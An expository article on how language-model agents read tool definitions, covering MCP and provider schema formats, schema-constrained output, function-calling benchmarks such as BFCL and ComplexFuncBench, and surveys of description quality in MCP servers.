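# Tool descriptions and registries for language-model agents: how they guide function calls and how well they work

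## What a tool definition contains and how a model uses it

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot look up today's exchange rate, query a company's database or send an email. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are functions outside the model that can be run at its request. An agent is a program that lets a model choose which tools to use, and in what order, until it has finished a task.

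A model reads a tool's written definition, not its code. The definition gives the tool's name, describes what it does and lists the inputs it needs. The model uses the definition and the user's request to decide whether the tool is useful and what inputs to supply. A bad definition can therefore lead a model to overlook or misuse a good tool, and surveys of published definitions have found flaws in most of them.

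### One definition, field by field

Suppose a travel company wants its assistant to convert prices. Its developer might write the definition below in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets applications discover and call tools provided by separate programs.

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Converts a sum of money from one currency to another at a daily reference rate. Use it when the user asks what an amount is worth in another currency. Do not use it to forecast rates or to send money. Returns the converted sum, the rate and the date of the rate. Excludes bank fees.",
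  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "minimum": 0,
        "description": "Sum to convert, in the source currency, e.g. 250"
      },
      "from_currency": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP", "JPY"],
        "description": "Currency the user has"
      },
      "to_currency": {
        "type": "string",
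        "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP", "JPY"],
        "description": "Currency the user wants"
      },
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "format": "date",
        "description": "Day of the rate, YYYY-MM-DD. Omit for the latest rate."
      }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "from_currency", "to_currency"],
    "additionalProperties": false,
    "examples": [
      {"amount": 250, "from_currency": "USD", "to_currency": "EUR"}
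    ]
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "converted": {"type": "number"},
      "rate": {"type": "number"},
      "rate_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["converted", "rate", "rate_date"],
    "examples": [
      {"converted": 230, "rate": 0.92, "rate_date": "2026-12-04"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values inside braces. (The exchange rate is invented.)

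The name, `convert_currency`, is the string the model writes to call the tool. In Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, names can have up to 128 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. Anthropic also suggests starting each name with the service's name when an agent's tools span several services, as in `github_list_prs`.

The description is free text, and the one above covers what the tool does, when to use it, when not to use it, what it returns and one limitation. Anthropic asks for at least three or four sentences and calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs. OpenAI, in its guide to function calling, proposes an "intern test" to check whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. If not, the developer should add answers to the questions the intern would ask. Neither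 guide backs this advice with measurements. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, point out that a description is both a specification and a prompt. Programmers have much more practice writing specifications than prompts. In the example above, the sentence about daily reference rates is part of the specification, and the sentence that begins "Use it when" is part of the prompt.

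The parameter schema is the structured part of the definition, written in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for specifying which JSON objects are valid. `type` specifies the kind of value, such as a number, text or a list. `enum` lists all the allowed values, so this tool accepts only four currencies. `minimum` rules out negative amounts. JSON Schema treats a field as optional unless it is listed under `required`, so a call can leave out `date`. It also allows unknown extra fields unless the author sets `additionalProperties` to false. This schema still allows some mistaken calls, such as converting dollars to dollars.

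Parameter names matter as well as parameter types. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends `user_id` over `user`, and by the same reasoning, `from_currency` is better than `source`. OpenAI advises designing the schema so that a nonsensical call cannot be written. Its example of a bad design is a light switch with separate true-or-false inputs, `on` and `off`, because a model could set both to true.

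The examples come last. The input example shows that a call may omit the date and that the amount is a number with no currency sign. The output example shows what the model will have to read after the call. Anthropic recommends input examples for tools with nested or format-sensitive inputs. Each simple example adds roughly 20 to 50 tokens, and each complicated one adds 100 to 200 (a token is a word or a fragment of one). OpenAI also suggests examples, especially to fix a recurring failure, but warns that they may hurt the performance of models that reason at length before answering.

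The same parts go by different names from one provider to the next, and some have no slot of their own.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `name` | `name` | `name` |
| Description | `description` | `description` | `description` |
| Parameter schema | `parameters` | `input_schema` | `inputSchema` |
| Example inputs | in the description | `input_examples` | inside the schema |
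| Form of the output | in the description | in the description | `outputSchema` |
| Switch for enforcing the schema | `strict` | `strict` | none |

### One request through the loop

A customer of the travel company asks what their 250 dollars are worth in euros. OpenAI describes the exchange that follows as five steps, and other providers work in much the same way.

1. The application sends the customer's message to the model's provider together with the tool definitions. The provider's software turns the definitions into text and puts them in the model's context, meaning everything the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's software builds a special system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) out of a sentence announcing the tools, some formatting rules, the definitions themselves and whatever instructions the developer has added.
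2. The model either answers in ordinary prose or emits a structured call. Here it emits the name `convert_currency` and the arguments `{"amount": 250, "from_currency": "USD", "to_currency": "EUR"}`, and then it stops. It has already made a judgement, because the customer typed "dollars" and several countries have those.
3. The application reads the call, checks it and runs the code.
4. The application sends a second request containing the conversation so far, the call and the result, with an identifier that ties the result to the call.
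5. The model writes a reply ("about 230 euros"), or it makes another call and the loop goes round again.

The model does not run tools itself. The developer's application usually runs them, though providers run some, such as Anthropic's web search, on their own machines.

Step 1 adds to the cost of every request, and longer descriptions add more. OpenAI bills tool definitions as input tokens and counts them against the context limit, whether or not the model calls a tool. Anthropic also charges for definitions and, on Claude Opus 5.5, adds a fixed 286 tokens to any request that includes at least one tool, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

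For step 3, *Gecko* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for refining agents' tool calls, describes a fairly typical order of checks. The software parses the call and finds the matching operation. It confirms that the call includes every required field and no undefined ones, then checks each value against its declared type, and finally tests numeric bounds, allowed values and text patterns. Any failure produces an error message. Developers can also have a language model compare the arguments with the schema's written descriptions. Before a call with serious effects, such as spending money, the application can stop and ask for approval. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

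The specification separates two kinds of failed call. A protocol error covers an unknown tool or a malformed request, and a model is unlikely to recover from it. A tool execution error covers problems such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range. The server returns it as an ordinary result with an error flag, so that the model can read the message and try again. If a customer asks for next Friday's rate, for example, the model needs a message stating that the date must not be in the future, because it could not identify the problem from a bare error code.

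The arrangement is only a few years old. The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) cites 2023 papers by Schick and colleagues and others in which the model's input contains a handful of tool descriptions along with the user's query. OpenAI launched function calling in June 2023 and renamed the feature "tools" late that year, according to the chatbot vendor Kommunicate. The version label in Anthropic's *Tool use examples* suggests that Anthropic had a beta version by April 2024. Also in 2024, OpenAI added a mode that forces arguments to fit the schema.

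### The choice in formal terms

Write a tool as a tuple *tᵢ* = (*nᵢ*, *dᵢ*, *sᵢ*, *gᵢ*), where *n* is the name, *d* the description, *s* the parameter schema and *g* the implementation, that is, the code that runs. The model gets only the visible part, *vᵢ* = (*nᵢ*, *dᵢ*, *sᵢ*). Given a request *q*, the history *h* of earlier calls and results, and a list of *m* visible parts, it picks an action *a* from {0, 1, …, *m*}, where 0 means no call, and if it picks a tool it also writes arguments *x*. Models sample their output, so the choice is a probability distribution:

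P(*a*, *x* | *q*, *h*, *v*₁, …, *vₘ*) = P(*a* | *q*, *h*, *v*₁, …, *vₘ*) × P(*x* | *a*, *q*, *h*, *v*₁, …, *vₘ*)

The first factor is tool selection and the second is filling in the arguments. A call is well formed if the schema *sₐ* permits *x*, and correct if running *gₐ*(*x*) does what the request needed. When no listed tool would do that, the correct action is 0, which is abstention.

The right-hand side does not include the implementation *g*, so if two tools have identical records and one is broken, the model has no basis for preferring the working one until it has tried them and seen the results. Two tools that run the same code can also get very different shares of the calls if their records differ. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, build their experiments on this separation between a tool's record and its code. Their tuple has four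 visible fields because they count the name of the server that offers the tool separately from the tool's own name. They also treat the candidates as an ordered list, because a tool's position can affect the choice. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) uses the same three visible fields as above and lets the model issue several calls in one step, which the formula allows if *a* becomes a set.

Providers let developers restrict the model's choice of tool. Under the default setting, the model may call any tool or none. A "required" setting, which Anthropic names "any", makes the model call some tool. A forced call specifies the tool and leaves the model to choose only the arguments, while "none" prevents tool calls. Anthropic is phasing out forced calls, and its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an error if a developer tries one. With those models, the developer has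 to rely on the definitions and the prompt.

A model should also hold off on calling a tool when the request lacks an input the tool needs. If the customer asks "how much is that in euros?" without having mentioned a sum, the model should ask for the amount. Anthropic reports that its Opus models are much more likely to detect a missing input than its Sonnet models, which may fill in a plausible value. In its example, a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model looks up New York.

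### What schema-constrained output guarantees

A model writes its call one token at a time. Ordinarily, it can give the amount as "two hundred and fifty" or invent a parameter called `currency_from`. Schema-constrained output makes such errors impossible. The provider's software compiles the parameter schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are legal. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the rules, and the model samples from the rest. After writing `"to_currency":`, for example, the model can only give one of the four listed codes as the value.

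Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the tool name will be one of those provided and that the input will follow the schema, so a booking function that expects a whole number of passengers gets `2` and never `"two"`. Cohere's *Parameter types for tool use (function calling)* similarly rules out invented tool names or parameters, missing required parameters and wrong types.

OpenAI's strict mode supports only part of JSON Schema. It requires every object to forbid extra fields and every field to be required. The currency definition as written breaks the second rule because `date` is optional. To fix this, the developer lists `date` under `required` and changes its type to text-or-null. The model then writes null when it has no date.

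All of this concerns only the form of a call. For example, `{"amount": 250, "from_currency": "EUR", "to_currency": "USD"}` satisfies the schema but gives the customer the wrong answer. When asked to forecast next year's rate, the model can also make a correctly formed call to a tool that does not make forecasts. The constraint cannot supply missing facts either, yet once the model has started a call, it must fill every required field, even one the user has said nothing about.

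Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how often small open models' calls were well-formed and how often they were correct, using the fourth version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's calls with known right answers. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing the schema raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the gain probably came from calls that had the right content but were malformed. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced well-formed calls every time, and enforcement left their shares of correct calls unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. When no available function fitted the request, however, Llama correctly made no call 79% of the time and Mistral only 46%. Current frontier models would presumably score much higher, but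 enforcing a schema cannot stop any model from filling in a wrong value that the schema permits.

The remaining errors tend to be mundane. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists several from BFCL. In one, the model chose an allowed value that was wrong, and in another, it left the city out of a tax calculation because the schema made it optional. In other cases, the rule is in the wrong part of the definition. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives the example of Google Calendar, whose documentation states a limit of 250 entries per page of results in the parameter's description but not in its schema. JSON Schema can express a maximum, but software that enforces the schema cannot enforce a limit stated only in prose.

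Constraints may even reduce accuracy, at least in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was well formed, but 91.5% were right when the prompt merely asked for JSON, compared with 48.0% when the decoder enforced the same schema. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, such as a 180-minute entry for a 30-minute meeting. Ray argues that a model this small has little capacity to spare and that following a rigid format competes with working out the answer. He therefore recommends letting the model reason freely first and imposing the format at the end. The calendar result comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and another small model, SmolLM2, gained accuracy under constraint in Ray's wider tests, so the result shouldn't be taken as a warning about large hosted models.

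Anthropic presents strict mode as removing the need to validate and retry calls. That seems fair for the form of a call. But a server that offers tools to unknown clients cannot determine what produced a call, and the MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs.

### MCP and its tool fields

Without a shared standard, every application needs its own code to connect to every service. Anthropic proposed MCP to remove this need, and Hasan and colleagues count OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among its adopters. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client inside the application connects to it. The main messages the client sends are `tools/list`, which returns the server's tool definitions, and `tools/call`, which runs one of the tools with given arguments. The travel company's converter could be an MCP server, which any application with an MCP client could use.

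The specification dated 2026-07-28 gives a tool eight possible fields, all listed in the documentation of GenMCP, a software library generated from the official schema. Three of them, `name`, `description` and `inputSchema`, make up the visible part of the tuple. `title` and `icons` are for display to people. `outputSchema` defines the form of the result, and a server that declares one must follow it. `annotations` hold claims about the tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. `_meta` carries extra metadata. The application determines which fields reach the model. In the workflow that Hasan and colleagues describe, it passes on the name, description and input schema.

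Tool names only need to be unique within one server. If an application connects to two servers that both offer a tool called `search`, the specification advises adding a prefix to tell them apart. The name the model receives may therefore differ slightly from the one the tool's author wrote.

The July revision was the largest since the protocol's launch, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) team's post on the release candidate. Two of its changes affect tool definitions. The first, recorded in the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, lets schemas use any keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema. According to the accepted Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, the input must still be an object, but tool authors can combine conditions. For example, the currency tool could require exactly one of two inputs, a sum to spend or a sum to receive. A given provider's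 strict mode may not be able to enforce such a rule.

The protocol also no longer keeps sessions, so a server cannot rely on the connection to preserve information from the previous call. The specification suggests that the server return an explicit handle instead. For example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model copies into each later call. If baskets expire after a day, the specification recommends stating this in the tool's description, where the model can read it before deciding to create one.

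Servers should also list their tools in a stable order. The stated reason is that an unchanged list lets the application and the provider reuse earlier work. A stable order also means that a tool that happens to come first will tend to stay first, which matters when studying how models choose tools.

### The public catalogue and the list in context

People use "registry" for two different things. One is a catalogue of servers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the official one as a central store of metadata about publicly accessible servers, backed by Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, among others. The Model Context Protocol (2025) team opened it as a preview in September 2025, with no guarantee that the data would last, and it was still a preview in July 2026. Developers publish a file called `server.json` there, and the Model Context Protocol working group in charge says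 the registry is for clients, smaller registries that redistribute the data, and end users looking for servers to install. Its maintainers can remove entries for spam, malicious code or impersonation, but the launch post does not list unclear tool descriptions as grounds for removal.

The other is the list of definitions in a model's context when it chooses. To get from the catalogue to this list, someone finds the currency server and connects an application to it, the client requests the server's tools, and the application selects which definitions to show the model. Only this final list counts as *v*₁, …, *vₘ* in the formula above. A tool can therefore be in the catalogue for years without its definition being shown to any model.

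The two also differ greatly in size. Li and colleagues worked with metadata for 367,174 MCP tools. OpenAI suggests, as a soft limit, starting each turn with fewer than 20 functions and letting the model search for the rest when it needs them.

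## Benchmarks with known right answers: how calls go wrong

The simplest test of tool use gives a model a request and a list of tool definitions, then compares its call with an answer worked out beforehand. These benchmarks show fairly clearly which mistakes models make, but rarely whether a definition caused them, because the definitions stay the same throughout the test.

### The kinds of failure

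In the table's examples, the travel company's agent has two tools, `convert_currency`, which was defined earlier, and `transfer_money`, which sends funds. Unless the table gives a different request, the customer asks what 250 dollars is worth in euros.

| Failure | Example | Would enforcing the schema prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| No call when the request needs one | The model answers "about 230 euros" from memory | No |
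| Wrong tool | The model calls `transfer_money` | No |
| Invented tool | The model calls `get_exchange_rate`, which does not exist | Yes |
| Missing argument | The call has no `to_currency` | Yes, if the schema requires it |
| Invented parameter | The call includes `include_fees: true` | Yes |
| Invented value | The customer gives no sum, and the model puts 100 | No |
| Wrong value | The call converts euros to dollars | No |
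| Wrong format | The amount is "250 dollars" instead of 250 | Yes, if the schema states the format |
| Call where abstention was right | The customer asks for next year's rate, and the model calls the converter anyway | No |

Jobs that take several calls can fail in other ways. The model may convert the first of three hotel prices and then stop. It may also fill in a value it doesn't have yet, such as a booking number that an earlier call should have returned. This second error was the most common failure in the multi-step tasks of *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025).

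Benchmarks count these failures differently, so their percentages are hard to compare. *PluginEval* (2026) puts each failed request into one category, such as a missed call, a needless call or an argument error. If a request needs three tools and the model calls only two correctly, the whole request fails. A benchmark that scored each call separately would give the same output two-thirds credit.

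Models can leave out needed calls much more often than they choose wrong tools. *MultiCAT-Bench* tested ten models on 3,789 cases generated with GPT-5 family models. About 99.8% of the tools the models named were right, but they named only about 81% of the tools they should have.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

The best-known of these benchmarks is BFCL, which Verma used to study schema enforcement. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls.

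Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces one item from the benchmark. A user says a die has a 60% chance of landing on six and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model is given one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which requires the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The correct call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

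Comparing calls as plain text would be too strict, because a call that lists `k` before `n` means the same thing. BFCL therefore turns each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a representation of its structure. The function's name is at the root, each parameter has a branch, and each branch ends in a value. The reference answer specifies a function *f*₀ and, for each parameter *p*, a set *Vₚ* of accepted values. A call to function *f* with arguments *x* passes if it meets all these conditions:

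- *f* = *f*₀.
- The call includes every required parameter and no undefined ones.
- Every value *xₚ* in the call has the right type and belongs to *Vₚ*.

The whole item fails if any condition fails. For the currency request, the accepted sets would be {250} for the amount, {USD} for the source and {EUR} for the target, and the call could omit the date. This check doesn't require running the function, so it extends easily to thousands of functions. For some items, BFCL can also run the call to see whether it works, according to EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models.

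### Abstention, parallel calls and conversations

BFCL tests abstention by offering the model tools that do not fit the request and counting any call as an error. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined such errors in three models trained on different data. Asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model called `lawsuit_search`. The three models made between 6 and 17 needless calls on 240 items, and each time the offered tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request.

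A model that never called a tool would get full marks on these items, so abstention scores mean little without scores for making calls. Training can change abstention scores a great deal. For the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers added tool definitions to training conversations that needed no tool. The 8-billion-parameter version scored nearly twice as high on abstention as its predecessor, which the developers attribute to this change.

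Parallel items require several calls at once, as when a customer asks what 250 dollars are worth in both euros and pounds. The calls can be in any order, but none can be missing. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports results for three models. One made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of the items that required several calls to different functions, while another did so on 5.5%. Unparseable output was rare, at 2% or less for all three models.

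BFCL's third version added conversations in which the user makes a series of requests and the tools act on a simulated system, such as a set of files. After each turn, the evaluator compares the system's state with the expected state. The conversations fall into four groups of 200: ordinary ones, ones with a very long context, ones in which a needed function is missing, and ones in which the user leaves out a needed input. The last two groups test abstention again, but in the middle of a job.

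A conversation passes only if every turn does, so scores fall quickly as conversations get longer. A model that got each turn right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 33% of five-turn conversations.

### Results from late 2026

V4, the newest version on Berkeley's package page, adds web search and memory tasks. The team announced it in July 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code page. *CAREFUL-Bench* (November 2026) still used the package's March 2026 release.

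Web search and memory make up 40% of V4's total score, and conversations another 30%. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can read one definition and make one correct call, and the scores for each group are more useful.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026) reports a mean accuracy of 78.6% for 14 models on 309 single-turn tasks from BFCL V4. On BFCL's curated items, the models averaged 86.1% when there was one function and 95.4% when they had to choose between several. On "live" items, which use functions and requests that Salesforce describes as contributions from hobbyists and companies, the averages were 76.6% and 73.1%. Untidy function definitions in the live items might explain some of the gap, but the requests differ too, and the group with the 95.4% average had only 20 tasks.

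Small models do much worse in conversations. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), also from August, gives these scores for two open models before any extra training, as percentages of 60 test tasks per group averaged over three runs:

| Model | Ordinary | Long context | Missing function | Missing input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.2 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.0 | 28.3 | 11.7 | 24.4 |

Before training on *PROOF-Gen*'s generated examples, Gemma never handled a missing function correctly. After training, it did so 15.6% of the time and Qwen did so 31.7% of the time, although Qwen's long-context score fell to 21.1%.

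November's *TOUMAII* (2026) reports the same contrast for IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, which scored 76.5% on live single-turn items and 23.0% in conversations. All three models are small, and current frontier models presumably score far higher. In 2025, Patil and colleagues found that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls but had more trouble with memory and long sequences of decisions.

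Some failures in conversations have causes other than misreading a tool definition. BFCL stops a conversation and counts it as a failure when it exceeds the model's context limit or reaches BFCL's step limit. In *CAREFUL-Bench*'s tests of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, this happened in 1 to 62 of the 200 long-context conversations, depending on the model. Scores also vary between identical runs. *PROOF-Gen* found differences of up to 3.3 percentage points within a group, caused only by small variations in how the servers ran the model.

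### Calls that depend on earlier calls

Many benchmark requests state the values a call needs, but in ordinary use a model often has to work a value out or get it from another tool first. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 tasks of this kind, built from 43 functions of the travel site Booking.com. The tasks cover hotels, flights, car hire, attractions and taxis, and 400 combine more than one of these areas. In one type of task, a user wants a hotel with a pool and free wifi. The search tool accepts these only as codes, `facility::433` and `facility::107`, which the model has to get from another function.

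An average task takes 3.26 steps and 5.07 calls, since one step can contain several calls. To score each step, the benchmark's software goes through three stages:

1. It checks that the function exists, that no required argument is missing and that the types are right. If not, it returns a specific error message, and the model can try again.
2. It pairs each remaining call with the reference call it most resembles.
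3. It accepts a call if it is identical to its reference call, if both calls get the same response, or if GPT-4o judges that they mean the same thing.

This method is more lenient than BFCL's tree comparison. If a hotel search assumes one adult by default, a call that omits the number of adults gets the same response as a call that specifies one, so both count as right. "NY" can also match "New York". But the method relies partly on GPT-4o's judgement.

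Zhong and colleagues tested models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 61.0% of the tasks, GPT-4o 60.5% and the open model Qwen2.5-72B 40.1%. Llama 3.1 405B completed only 4.0%, because it made calls in the wrong order and invented many arguments. About a fifth of the errors by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o came from stopping before they had made all the necessary calls.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how untidy real conversations are. Human annotators wrote 109 conversations, involving 86 sets of functions, in which users change their minds, leave out details, make several requests at once or ask for things that no tool can do. The researchers turned these into 506 examples, each of which gives the model the original conversation up to a point where a call is due and asks it to make that call. An early mistake therefore cannot affect later calls, as it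 can in BFCL.

CONFETTI also compares syntax trees, but it gives partial credit for text. A separate model, AlignScore, rates how closely a text argument agrees with the reference, while numbers and other values must match exactly. Amazon's Nova Pro did best, with about 40%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 35.5%. (The researchers also work at Amazon.)

Scores were much lower when a request needed several calls in a row, such as looking up an employee's number and then their remaining holiday. On chains of two calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 21.5%, and on longer chains almost every model failed most of the time. Part of this drop occurs because CONFETTI multiplies the scores of the calls in a chain, so two calls that each score 0.4 produce a chain score of 0.16.

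All 506 examples need a call, so they don't test abstention. A second set of 663 turns does, with another model classifying each response as asking for information, giving it, refusing the request, calling a function or doing something else. The reference response is a request for more information in 110 turns and a refusal in 32.

### Wrong values and the number of parameters

Models often choose the right tool and then give it a wrong value. In ComplexFuncBench, wrong values accounted for 78.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors and a large share of the errors by the three other models that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

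Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, also found that argument errors were the most common kind, using a quite different method. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the tool definitions of seven MCP servers and had it write realistic requests along with the calls that would answer them. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the calls. Of 448 turns, 60.5% lost marks for arguments, 29.1% for the order of calls and 28.6% for the choice of tools. Only 1.3% lost marks for calling a tool unnecessarily, but that figure means little because the system set out to write requests that needed tools.

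Full marks is a demanding standard, and most of these errors were partial. Average argument scores for the seven servers ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 out of 1. Unlike BFCL, *Agent Seer* has no reference answers, so its results depend on one model scoring another model's calls. When Qwen3.5, a model from a different company, scored the same material, its scores agreed fairly well with Gemini's, and wrong values were again by far the most common argument problem.

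Only 3 of 893 calls were to invented tools. All three occurred with the server for Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The model called `fetch`, `revert` and `filter-repo`, which are real Git commands that this server did not offer. It had presumably learned them in training and used them despite having a list of the server's tools.

Scores also tended to fall as the number of parameters per tool rose. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.60 across the seven servers and −0.29 across 222 individual tools. The Git server had the lowest average score, 0.857, and the most parameters, averaging 11.2 per tool. No other server averaged more than 3.6. Seven Git tools have a parameter called `ref`, but its meaning varies. In one tool it is the commit (a saved version of the code) to start from, and in another it is the version to compare against.

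These correlations can't establish that tool authors should cut parameters. Seven servers are too few for a reliable estimate, so the usual 95% interval around −0.60 is wide, from about −0.93 to +0.28. Much of the correlation also comes from Git. Among the other six servers, it is only about −0.23.

The result for 222 tools is statistically firmer, but the relationship is weak, since the number of parameters accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. Tools on the same server also share a subject and a style of documentation, so they aren't 222 independent cases.

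Tools with many parameters also often do more complicated jobs, and more of their inputs may be optional. The share of optional parameters had a slightly stronger correlation with the servers' scores, at −0.66. The requests that the model wrote for these tools may have been harder, too. More parameters also mean more chances for error, even if a model fills in each one equally well. Separating these explanations would require giving a model the same requests with versions of the same tool that have more and fewer parameters.

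### Right calls that count as wrong

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested whether models could handle the same request in different words. They took 200 single-turn BFCL items and had Llama 3.1 70B reword the requests without changing the meaning. All nine models scored 7 to 17.5 percentage points lower on the reworded requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 91.5% to 84.5%, and Granite 3.1 8B fell from 94.5% to 77%.

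Flaws in the benchmark probably caused most of this drop. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched values, but many of those values were acceptable. In one item about the humidity in Miami, the accepted locations were "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", so a model that entered only the state would have passed. The reworded request used "Miami,FL", so the models entered "Miami, FL" and were marked wrong.

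Their other test gives better evidence of real mistakes. They kept the original requests but added related tools to each item, raising the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 7.5 points, and the errors were a mix of wrong tools and wrong arguments. When a user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent fetched the entire league table, although another tool could look up a single team. Even this is a debatable failure, because the table would include the answer. With 200 items, a one-point drop is only two items, so the smallest differences could easily be chance.

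Spoken requests produce value errors that are harder to excuse. *BFCL Audio* has about 6,200 tasks with background noise, accents and stumbles. Noise made every system noticeably worse, and even the best one dropped by about 10%. An assistant that mistakes "Austin" for "Boston" can make a well-formed call that books a flight to the wrong city. Noise in tool names, unfamiliar notation and very long lists of tools can also cause errors.

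Reference answers can also be wrong, and a model can then lose marks for a correct call. Human annotators produced the reference answers in *CONFETTI*, but *Switchcraft* (2026) found that some had the wrong function or values that did not fit the conversation. For that paper, GPT-5 checked all 506 examples, and a person decided what to do about each one it flagged.

### Why failures are hard to trace to a definition

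Suppose a model gives the currency converter the date `04/12/2026` instead of `2026-12-04`. The definition might not have specified the format, or the model might have ignored a clear instruction. A benchmark would record the same error in both cases. If every model fails an item, the definition or the reference answer is suspect. If only the weaker models fail, the definition could still be at fault, because a clearer one might have let them succeed.

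The hotel codes in ComplexFuncBench present the same difficulty. GLM-4-Long got this parameter wrong more than 40% of the time. According to Zhong and colleagues, a model has to infer from the parameter's description that it should call another function first. More explicit instructions might have fixed many of these errors, but everyone who ran the benchmark used the same description.

Benchmark designers may also remove the flaws that would be most interesting to study. Zhong and colleagues found that the function descriptions on the website they used were incomplete and sometimes incorrect, so they corrected them by hand before testing any models. They also made sure no task offered two functions that did the same job. These choices made sense for comparing models fairly, but they mean the scores cannot measure how much harm the original descriptions would have done.

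## Surveys of published tool registries: what definitions look like in practice

Several surveys of the tool definitions that real servers publish suggest that almost all schemas are valid, but that most descriptions are brief and omit details that developers' guides recommend, and that some are wrong about what the tool does.

The official MCP registry contains no tool definitions because its format has no place for them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected every entry in August 2026, covering 72,606 versions of 21,643 servers, and found none. Researchers surveying definitions therefore have to start the servers and request their tool lists, or extract the definitions from source code.

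### Descriptions scored against a rubric

Hasan and colleagues connected to 103 MCP servers and requested their tool lists, which contained 856 tools as of August 2025. All the servers had appeared in earlier benchmark studies. Organisations such as PayPal, GitHub and Microsoft maintain 23 of them, and the open-source community maintains the other 80.

The researchers looked for "smells", a software engineering term for signs of poor design that are not necessarily errors. They drew up a six-part rubric for good descriptions from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and Reddit discussions. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) then scored every description from 1 to 5 on each part, and an average below 3 counted as a smell.

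One of the weak descriptions they found, for PayPal's `create_invoice` tool, reads in full "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The table compares this description with the rubric and gives the share of all 856 tools that had each smell.

| Part | What the rubric looks for | What `create_invoice` lacks | Tools with the smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and returns | Whether it also sends the invoice | 56.0% |
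| Usage guidance | When to use the tool and when not to | Any mention of when to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | What the tool cannot do | Any limits, such as on currencies | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means and does | Any mention of its inputs | 84.3% |
| Length | At least two or three sentences | All but four words | 79.1% |
| Examples | Examples that support an explanation and do not replace it | Both examples and explanation | 77.9% |

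97.1% of the tools had at least one smell, and only 25 had none. If the smells had occurred independently, there would probably have been no clean tools, so developers who get one part right apparently tend to get the others right too.

Official servers did no better than community ones, and none of the differences in their scores was statistically significant. With only 23 official servers, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but the test statistics suggest that any gap is small. A randomly chosen server from one group would outscore a randomly chosen server from the other between 41% and 53% of the time, depending on the part of the rubric (counting ties as half).

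Some of the smell rates probably overstate the problem. The rubric gives the lowest mark for parameter explanation when a definition explains its inputs only in the schema. The currency converter defined earlier does this, so it would count as having "opaque parameters" even though the model reads the schema along with the description.

The finding that 56% of tools have an "unclear purpose" depends on small differences in score. The three models gave a tool called `airbnb_search` scores of 3, 2 and 3, where 3 means that a basic explanation is present but lacks detail. Two of the scores met the threshold of 3, but the average of 2.7 put the tool among the 56%. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of threshold is subjective.

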